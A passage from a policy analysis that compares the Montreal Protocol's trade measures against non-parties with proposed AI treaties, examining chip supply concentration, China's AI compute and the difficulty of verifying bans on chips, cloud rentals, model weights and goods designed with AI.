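The last rule covers any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one, including smartphone chips. The ozone treaty had separate rules for CFCs and for refrigerators containing them. Article VI doesn't distinguish between chips and products containing them, so it is unclear whether a member could sell a phone to a non-member.

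*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has almost the same trade rules as the book's draft but puts different governments in charge. The book's draft gives every party a vote in an annual conference and sets up a council of fifteen that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the MIRI version, the council at first consists of the United States and China. Each can veto decisions by the technical body that oversees sales, and both must agree before any member sells chipmaking equipment, even to another member.

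Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. A country might otherwise join, build its own chip industry and then leave. The ozone treaty was stricter about the product than the technology, since it banned sales of CFCs to non-parties but only discouraged exports of the technology for making them.

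An outsider would regain access to chips by joining. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and open it to monitoring. A government that wanted its own chip industry could join, accept all the limits and still be refused chipmaking equipment.

Under the book's draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or send them to a place the agency approved.

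### What outsiders could still rent

Neither trade clause would stop an outsider from using members' chips over the internet, though inspectors would watch those chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that members could later ban outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

As long as members kept renting AI to non-members, a country whose companies rent all their AI from abroad would lose little by staying out. It would also avoid the inspections and the limits on AI research that come with membership. The penalty would fall mainly on countries that want their own data centres or chip factories. Those countries are the more dangerous holdouts, so the clause might still achieve much of its purpose, though more by keeping chips from outsiders than by getting them to join.

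### When trade measures fail

Both drafts allow members to use force. Article XII covers "protective actions" against any state if credible evidence shows it is working towards superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members should use them as a last resort and, except in emergencies, should first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans.

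These actions apply to members and outsiders alike, so they punish a country for what it does, not for failing to join. They are also optional. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, signatories don't have to enforce the ban on superintelligence against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. By contrast, every member would have to refuse to sell chips to outsiders unless the treaty's officials authorised the sale.

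The ozone treaty could work without force because a few small holdouts did little damage. Both AI drafts assume that one country building superintelligence would endanger everyone, so getting nearly every country to join would not be enough.

### Keeping out the products of outsiders

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post on the forum LessWrong, also recommends banning imports of AI services developed in non-party countries. Its reasoning resembles the unilateral-handicap objection. Firms outside the agreement could undercut those inside by cutting corners on safety, and the firms that lost business would lobby their governments against joining.

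But Article VI does not require members to ban imports, and Article XII mentions trade restrictions only as a step to try before force. As both texts stand, a member could lawfully buy AI services from an outsider that had accepted no limits. A first mover's firms would then depend on each member government to protect them. By contrast, the ozone treaty banned imports from non-parties three years before it banned exports to them.

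Under the plan by Trager and others, a new international organisation would certify governments, rather than companies, for meeting standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods' supply chains embody AI. They could also stop selling specialised AI hardware to those countries. Refusing the trade would itself be a condition of certification, as it was for non-parties seeking exemption from the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

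"Goods whose supply chains embody AI" could cover almost anything a company designed, made or shipped with the help of AI. Trager's rule would face, on a much larger scale, the problem that made the Montreal Protocol's parties give up on restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

Other proposals rely less on trade. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes prohibiting AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. Parties could not transfer such systems to anyone, but the treaty would not cut off trade with countries that refused to sign.

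Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" in the 2025 review that describes Trager's plan. Members would pause development if the risk became unacceptable, so the condition concerns danger rather than reciprocity. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this treaty includes mutual verification, which would help with members that cheat but not with countries that never join. Ansari also describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed by Haydn Belfield and modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

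### Comparison with the ozone clause

| | Ozone treaty | Draft published with the book | MIRI agreement | Trager's certification plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from outsiders | Chemicals banned from 1990, listed products from 1993 | No standing ban | No standing ban | Goods whose supply chains embody AI banned |
| Exports to outsiders | Chemicals banned from 1993 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment normally refused | AI chips and chipmaking equipment normally refused | Members could refuse AI hardware |
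| Outsiders that comply | Exempt if they prove it with data | No stated exemption | Special arrangement suggested for Taiwan | Can seek certification |
| Start | Imports one year after the treaty took effect, exports four years after | No separate date | Staged introduction | When members adopt import rules |
| Help or rewards | Multilateral Fund | Supervised use of chips; voluntary funding for research and training | Supervised use of chips; help with costs suggested | Access to certified markets |

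The book's draft has no minimum participation clause, a serious omission because its trade ban could start with too few members. The MIRI agreement partly avoids the problem by assuming that the United States and China would lead it from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

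Neither draft exempts non-parties that follow the rules. A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban, so officials could in principle approve a sale to such a country. But the drafts give no test for when they should, and both reserve AI chips for parties. A government that accepted every limit but could not sign, perhaps because its parliament refused, would have no right to buy chips.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, could open its chip factories to inspection under an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Such an arrangement for chips is a better solution than the British reading of Article 4 in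 1993, because Taiwan would accept inspections in return.

### What joiners would get

The main reward in both drafts is permission to own AI chips and keep using existing AI under supervision. Members could make and own chips without provoking a protective response from other states. Scher and colleagues count this as a positive incentive, but it seems closer to lifting a threat than to offering a reward.

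The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests more generous terms. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and cover some of their costs. The team notes that members must also pay to monitor outsiders. This burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members, and it is most likely to deter small countries. The team expects the major economies to join early and do much of the monitoring, which would make joining cheaper for the rest.

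However, access to computing clusters would be a weak reward while outsiders could rent members' chips remotely. It would be worth much more if members also adopted the ban on remote access that the drafts leave for later.

The funding terms are even vaguer. Under the MIRI agreement, the council's members would fund the regular budget, so only the United States and China would pay at first. The book's draft would charge every party on a scale based on UN dues, and would let members contribute voluntarily to safety research and to helping one another build expertise. Miotti's proposal would have parties work together in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world.

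All of this falls far short of the Multilateral Fund. It is more like the general promise of help in the original Protocol, which did not persuade China or India to join.

An AI fund would also have to decide what to compensate countries for. The cost of converting a refrigerator factory can be estimated reasonably well. It is much harder to estimate what a country loses by not training a more capable model, because nobody knows what the model would have been able to do.

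### Which proposals cite the ozone treaty

Most people who cite the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI have not drafted a trade clause. Schwab cites the treaty's trade measures but leaves the details of an AI version open.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an AI proposal that would penalise countries that stay out, and they base it on arms control. Their precedents for refusing to sell to outsiders are the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, two groups of countries that coordinated their export controls, and recent American restrictions on chips. They cite the Montreal Protocol separately, as an example of a treaty that led the US Congress to change domestic law.

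Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, includes the Protocol in a survey of how treaties end and how members leave them. Finke expects countries that sign an AI agreement to press others to join, but also plans for the possibility that this fails. If an outsider bought enough chips to catch up, members could withdraw on four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This answers the handicap objection by letting members leave rather than penalising the outsider. A member of the book's treaty could not respond this way, because it would have to give up its large clusters before leaving.

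The choice of precedent affects the design, because Article 4 was meant to make outsiders join, while arms-control rules are meant to keep dangerous equipment away from them, which can work even if none of them join. Such rules can also fail, as they did when India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the NPT and North Korea did so after leaving it. The book's draft credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but treats even one outsider with superintelligence as a danger comparable to nuclear war.

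### What governments have agreed

In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, called this "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The restrictions were not a reciprocity clause, because they were not meant to make any country join a safety treaty, and China could not regain access by accepting limits on its AI developers.

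The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, has no penalty for countries that stay out. Its signatories promise to work on common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to build in ways to shut down their own models. The text mentions "clear incentives" to put safety first but does not connect them to trade.

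The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six signatory governments and remained open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch version also added "verification" to the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

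*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA rightly complained that it could not be enforced. But a trade penalty would have been premature, because the Paris Call sets no common risk limits and so provides little to measure an outsider against. The Montreal Protocol's parties had agreed on numerical limits, so they could tell whether a non-party was meeting them.

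Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, although their government did not. A clause like Article 4 applies to countries, not companies, so all three would have counted as outsiders.

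## Are there few enough producing countries for an AI ban to bite?

A trade ban hurts a non-party only if it can't easily make the goods itself or buy them elsewhere. In 1986 a few rich economies made and used most of the world's CFCs. Advanced AI chips come from even fewer places, so under a ban most countries would have nowhere else to buy them. China is the main exception, because it is building its own supply.

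### CFCs in 1986

The OECD gives figures for twenty countries and regions. They count CFCs and halons together and weight each tonne by its ozone-depleting potential.

| | Consumption in 1986 (weighted tonnes) | Share of the twenty | Consumption in 1994 (weighted tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | 32% | about 0 |
| European Community | 343,000 | 30% | 39,700 |
| Japan | 135,000 | 12% | 19,700 |
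| Russia | 129,000 | 11% | 32,600 (1993) |
| China | 46,600 | 4% | 90,900 |
| India | 2,390 | 0.2% | 7,000 |
| Fourteen others | 126,900 | 11% | 73,000 |

The top four users accounted for about 85 per cent of total use, and many of the main producers, including DuPont, were based there too. Auffhammer and colleagues could model the whole industry as two players.

This made agreement easier, because a handful of delegations could settle terms for most of the world's CFCs. The United States, the European Community and Japan together used 73 per cent of the twenty's total, which was probably enough to meet the treaty's two-thirds consumption test without anyone else. It also made exclusion easier, because once those three had joined, a country outside the treaty lost its biggest potential customers and, from 1993, most of its potential suppliers.

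But the concentration didn't last. By 1994 China's share of the twenty countries' consumption had risen from 4 to 35 per cent, as its use grew and the rich countries cut theirs. CFCs were not especially hard to make, as South Korea showed by rapidly expanding its output. A small number of producers at the start is therefore not enough, because it also matters how quickly an outsider can become one.

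### Who makes the chips

By that standard, AI chips are a much better target than CFCs. The table combines an industry breakdown by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, with later estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | Makes only an older type of machine |
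| Fabrication at 5 nanometres and below | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor to feed it data | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT is starting production |
| Packaging and testing | ASE, Amkor, JCET | Taiwan, United States, China | About a quarter of the market |

TSMC is the most important company in the table because it fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Few companies design the chips, too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, all American, took more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025.

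A newcomer can't enter this industry the way Korea expanded its CFC output. An EUV machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, and current export rules bar ASML from selling one to China. Even established firms are struggling to expand. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the scarcity gives the United States more leverage because new capacity takes years to build.

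The drawback of relying on so few suppliers is that members would lose control of an entire step if the Netherlands or Taiwan stayed out of the treaty. The ozone treaty never depended on one small economy in this way. The suppliers also depend on China, which has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*.

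### Where the computing power is

Finished chips are also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that about 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two countries' combined share is about as large as the top four users' share of CFCs was. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

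World compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, which makes a chip ban more damaging. If that growth continued, a country that kept its existing chips but could get no more would lose over two-thirds of its share of world compute within a year.

Renting out AI chips is much less concentrated than making them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud data centres in 39 countries and could confirm that customers could rent the type of processor used for AI in 30 of them. Members could cut off sales of new chips with the help of four or five governments, but a ban on remote access would need many more to cooperate, or at least the American companies that own so much of the hardware.

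The largest known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI in November 2026. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much computing equipment those units could cool. From this and estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that about 113,000 of its Ascend AI chips were running there.

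Those chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

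### Who builds the models

Frontier models come mostly from the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that, as of 30 July 2026, no developer in the middle powers they studied had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest, but their estimated compute was below the threshold. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

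An agreement to limit frontier training would need fewer parties than the Montreal Protocol did. But if one of the two producing countries refused to join, the other parties could not cut it off from frontier models, because it makes its own.

Members of an AI agreement could not easily deprive non-members of AI models. Refrigerator owners in countries outside the Montreal Protocol needed newly made CFCs whenever the gas leaked out, whereas an open-weight model has to be made only once. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on ordinary computers. Once a developer has released a model, the number of countries able to build one no longer limits who can use it. Members could still withhold their newest models and the chips needed to run large ones for many users.

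### A holdout with its own chips

The Montreal Protocol also had a producer among its holdouts, since China made its own CFCs before it joined. Chinese CFCs worked as well as DuPont's, but Chinese AI chips are worse than American ones, and there are far fewer of them.

In 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. The typical Huawei chip is much weaker, so Huawei's total output equals about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million and less than the Colossus 2 data centre alone contains. Huawei's best current chip has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

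Huawei's chip output depends on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Samsung shipped about 7 million of them that month. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

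China's AI companies have made up some of the shortfall with American chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. The existing controls therefore have large gaps, but China still relies heavily on foreign chips and would have more to lose from a treaty that closed those gaps.

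Chinese chips are nonetheless good enough for a growing share of AI work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips. The system already handles large numbers of real users. Half of its replies began within 277 milliseconds, even with very long inputs, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026).

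DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about half the chips of that type Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The finished site would have roughly as much computing power as Horinger does now.

Serving a model to users is easier than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. More recently, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

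A small share of the world's compute may still be enough to do what a treaty forbids. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Horinger's chips ran together at a third of their theoretical speed, they could complete 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours and 10²⁶ in about six weeks. The treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book sets its limit at 10²⁴. So a chip ban could stop China from keeping up with the largest American developers, but it would come too late to stop China from reaching either total.

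### Does a ban build up the rival?

Critics argue that chip restrictions create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese commentators often date their country's drive for its own chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) says many Chinese technology companies realised then that a foreign government could cut off their supplies overnight. It presents DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips as a result, and says AI developers now help build the domestic chip industry as well as buy from it.

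One plausible mechanism for this is feedback from developers. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI developers use it and report its faults. Epoch AI thinks export controls could start the same cycle at Huawei by pushing Chinese developers onto its chips. Protection from foreign competition also gives Chinese suppliers guaranteed buyers. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory, had capacity for 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that Chinese companies have responded to scarcity by getting more from the chips they have.

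Such efficiency may explain why China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet Scher and colleagues put its developers only about six months behind the American leaders. Such a short delay arguably suggests that chips matter less than their advocates claim. But many of the chips used for those Chinese models were American, so the delay is a poor guide to what China could do without them.

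One reply is that the restrictions still delay China, even if they also make it try harder. SMIC needs better lithography machines to print much finer circuits than it does now, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce such machines itself before 2030. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most about 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

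Selling China the chips would close the gap much faster. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million Nvidia H200s delivered in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

This comparison assumes China would buy the chips. The United States began allowing H200 sales in December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China under the new rules. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) describes a Reuters report that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

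Beijing's reluctance weakens the cases both for and against a ban. If China limits purchases even when they are legal, lifting a ban would not end its drive for independence, and a new ban would probably speed up that drive less than the first ones did. But threatening to withhold chips also puts less pressure on a government that is already turning them away. The smuggling suggests that Chinese companies want the chips more than Beijing does.

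On balance, the evidence suggests that exclusion would gain time, though probably only until the early 2030s. The ban would be most effective against holdouts other than China, because Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, let alone replace Nvidia as a supplier to the rest of the world. China could supply those countries with open-weight models much sooner than with chips.

A few years of leverage could be enough to persuade countries to join. South Korea, China and India all joined the Montreal Protocol within five years of its signing in September 1987. If Epoch AI's forecasts hold, an AI treaty signed in 2027 would have at least three years before Chinese chips came close to replacing American ones. But members would have to use that time to offer China terms it might accept.

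## Could inspectors recognise the banned AI goods and services?

A ban on trade with non-parties works only if officials can tell banned goods from permitted ones. They could do this fairly well for AI chips and, with help from cloud companies, for rented computing power. They would have little hope of doing it for downloaded models or products designed with AI. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs, and in 1993 they gave up on banning such goods.

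### Goods made with CFCs but not containing them

Customs officers could test a cylinder or a refrigerator for CFCs because the gas was still inside. But manufacturers also used CFCs to make products that contained none when finished. The OECD says these ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food.

The Protocol gave the parties until 1 January 1994 to decide whether they could feasibly restrict imports of such goods from non-parties. If they could, they were to draw up a list, and every party that did not object to it would have to ban the listed goods within a year of the list taking effect. The parties referred the question to their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of expert advisers, according to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat* (1993).

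In July 1993, the panel saw only two ways to identify these goods, by finding a residue of the chemical or by inspecting the factory (UNEP, *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee*, 1993).

A few products might keep some CFC residue. Inspectors could screen those with a portable gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a sample, and a laboratory could confirm the result. But governments had not agreed how to take and test samples, or how much residue would prove that a manufacturer had used CFCs. Some tests would also destroy the product.

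Most products would have little or no CFC residue. The panel concluded that nobody could feasibly tell whether a factory had used CFCs to clean electronic or metal parts, or to get plastic goods out of their moulds. In theory, a laboratory might examine the dirt left on a part for signs of CFC cleaning, but the panel knew of no study that had tried this.

Factory inspections would have needed the cooperation of exporting companies and their governments, and a non-party had little reason to help enforce a ban on its own goods. Inspectors would also have struggled to choose which factories to visit, because almost any product might have one component made with CFCs. No customs code could separate these products from the rest.

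The panel also doubted that a ban would achieve much. The parties could not have adopted a list before 1994, so the ban would have started in late 1996, months after developed countries were due to stop making CFCs. Nearly every country with a large industry making such goods had joined, and the holdouts already faced the other trade bans.

Government delegates endorsed the panel's advice at a meeting in Geneva, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993). That November in Bangkok, the panel told the full meeting of the parties that further restrictions would not encourage more countries to join (UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993)). The parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly.

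The parties had the same difficulty in 1997 with methyl bromide, a pesticide used on crops and in storage. The OECD reports that it was practically impossible to verify whether a producer had used it, so the parties banned trade with non-parties in the chemical but not in crops treated with it.

The panel opposed this ban partly because it would come too late and affect too few countries, so the 1993 decision does not prove that such bans are always impossible. If the big electronics exporters had still been outside the Protocol, the parties might have accepted an expensive and imperfect test.

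An American government laboratory later developed a test of that kind for the US tax authority. *Analytical Method for the Detection of Ozone Depleting Chemicals* (Lee, Dockendorff and Wright, 2007) describes the procedure. A technician opens the product, removes the circuit board, seals it in a plastic bag and flushes the bag with helium. An instrument analyses the gas at least twice at room temperature and at least twice more at 40°C. Solvent trapped in the board escapes faster when the board is warm, so a stronger signal at 40°C suggests that the solvent came from the board. The technician then repeats the analysis with a different instrument set-up to confirm which chemical it is.

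This is practical for an occasional audit but far too slow for a busy port. It also shows only that a solvent is present, not how much the factory used.

### What an AI clause might cover

Inspectors could recognise some of the things an AI clause might cover about as easily as a cylinder of CFCs, but others would be harder to recognise than a circuit board cleaned with CFCs.

| Covered by the clause | What someone could observe | Who could observe it | Main source of error |
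|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and chipmaking machines | Physical objects with distinctive parts | Manufacturers, customs officers, inspectors | Smuggling after the sale |
| Remote use of chips | Customer, hours of use, type of work | Cloud companies | False identities, and work split between companies |
| Remote use of models | Accounts, payments and requests | The company running the model | Resale by a customer in a member state |
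| Downloaded weights | Public releases, but few private copies | Anyone, at the time of release | A single missed copy is enough |
| Goods and services made with AI | Usually nothing in the product | The producer | Missing or false records |

### Chips and the machines that make them

AI chips are fairly easy to identify. The If Anyone Builds It treaty notes that current ones have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special components for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Factories make smartphone chips with some of the same processes, but inspectors could easily tell the two apart. The treaty also predicts that chip designs will change, so members would have to keep the definition up to date.

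Counting new chips should also be manageable. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs at only two or three plants. The drafters suggest monitoring memory production and processor fabrication, then following the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. The most advanced chipmaking machines are even easier to count because only ASML makes them.

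Tracking a chip after its first sale is much harder. Ansari notes that US export controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip and detect its diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either. Estimates of smuggling are therefore uncertain, and the top of Epoch AI's plausible range for smuggling into China is more than five times the bottom.

Chips that reported their own use would help inspectors. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Another proposal is to build about 10,000 security blocks into each chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and the chip would need a new licence to continue when it runs out. Together the blocks would take up less than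 1 per cent of an H100's area.

Nobody has yet produced a working prototype of such a meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take another four years to become common enough. If work began in 2027, members could not rely on them until sometime between 2032 and 2035. By then, China may no longer depend on foreign chips. Meters would also not cover the millions of chips already sold without them.

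*If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning all new AI chips if members could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. This would leave fewer chips to smuggle, but members would lose the benefits of using new ones for permitted work. They would still have to check that factories making other chips were not secretly making AI chips.

Smuggling weakens a chip ban but doesn't make it pointless. Smugglers have to obtain, hide and deliver every chip, as they did with every canister of CFCs. Each shipment that officials stop leaves the holdout with less computing power.

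### Renting chips over the internet

A company that rents out its chips keeps the hardware and can cut a customer off at once. It also keeps detailed billing records, including the type of chip, hours of use and amount of data moving between chips. Ansari judges that inspectors could use these records now, though each company sees only its own customers.

Software can also help identify what customers are doing. In tests covering ten kinds of AI model, it used signs such as power use and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be false alarms if training is rare. If 100 of a company's 10,000 jobs were AI training, and the software was wrong about 5 per cent of both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

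On a cloud that mostly rents out AI chips, training would be more common and the flags more reliable. But Ansari found no systematic tests of how accurate the software is when customers disguise their work. Training is also legal below the treaty's limit, so inspectors would need to know the size of a job as well as its type.

Customers could hide the size of a training run by splitting it among several cloud companies. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 830,000 hours of H100 time if the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed. A customer who split the run equally among ten companies would need about 115 chips from each for a month, and each company would see only a tenth of the limit. Training across separate sites is slower, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but a determined customer might accept the delay.

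Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would catch split jobs only if the companies pooled their totals and could tell when two customers were the same. They would need to check who owns and controls each customer, much as banks do. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

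None of these records would cover a data centre that a holdout owned and ran itself. Members could look for one from outside by measuring its electricity use, or its heat with infrared cameras. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 150 kilowatts on average. But weather simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power for long periods, and according to Ansari, nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training this way.

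### Using models over the internet

A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request, so it can close accounts that belong to customers in non-party states. Its main difficulty is knowing who the customer is. A firm in a member state could open an account, submit requests for a customer in a non-party state and pass back the answers. Unusually heavy use might reveal a large reseller, but a small one would look like any other business.

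AI services from non-parties would be harder to keep out, because they arrive over the internet and don't pass through customs. Members could order their banks to block payments to foreign developers, and could audit domestic businesses to see which models they use. These measures would probably work against well-known services and large companies, but they would do much less to stop an individual from using a free service through a VPN.

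### Why a border ban cannot stop a file

Downloaded weights are a harder problem because people can copy them without limit. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, though most people would download it instead.

A border ban can succeed without being perfect when buyers need a continuing supply. If officials had stopped 99 per cent of smuggled CFCs, buyers would have received only 1 per cent of what smugglers sent, and they would have needed more when their refrigerators leaked. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts to smuggle in an AI model would achieve very little, because a model is a file that can be copied. If people made 100 separate attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy got through, and that copy could then supply everyone in the country.

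A ban on importing weights would also put little pressure on a holdout, because a developer that gives its model away has no sales of it to lose. South Korea, by contrast, stood to lose sales if members stopped buying its refrigerators.

Officials can easily notice when a developer publishes a model's weights, and they can recognise exact copies by the file's digital fingerprint. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so users could avoid this check by compressing the model or training it slightly further. Members could forbid their own developers to publish weights, but this would work only until someone leaked, stole or published a comparable model elsewhere. After that, members would have to rely on controlling the chips needed to run the model for large numbers of people.

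### A pump designed with a banned model

Goods made with AI are the closest parallel to the circuit boards of 1993. Suppose a company in a non-party state uses a model trained far above the treaty's limit to design a more efficient water pump. It makes the pump from ordinary steel and ships it to a member state, where a customs officer has to decide whether to let it in.

The officer could not tell whether a banned model had designed the pump, even by taking it apart. Its shape might be unusual, but a human engineer or a permitted model could have produced the same design. The American test for solvents worked because some molecules stayed in the circuit board, but a design method leaves no chemical residue.

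Any evidence would be in the company's design files, its payments for AI services and the memories of its staff. The company controls most of this, and its government has no duty to help inspectors. If the company ran a downloaded model on its own computers, there might be no record of it outside the company.

Even with full access to the records, members would have to decide how much AI use was too much. The model might have designed the whole pump, checked one calculation or written the instruction leaflet. A rule against any AI use could soon cover most of a modern economy's exports. A narrower rule would need a threshold, and the panel didn't have one in 1993 either.

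The company could also avoid customs by emailing the design to a factory in a member state, which would make the finished pump a domestic product. Software and consultants' reports made with a banned model would cross the border just as easily.

The pump itself is harmless, as a circuit board was after the solvent had gone. Banning it would be meant to stop the company from profiting from a dangerous model and to protect competitors that followed the rules, but the clause can't do either if officials can't tell which pumps to ban.

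### Certifying countries or firms

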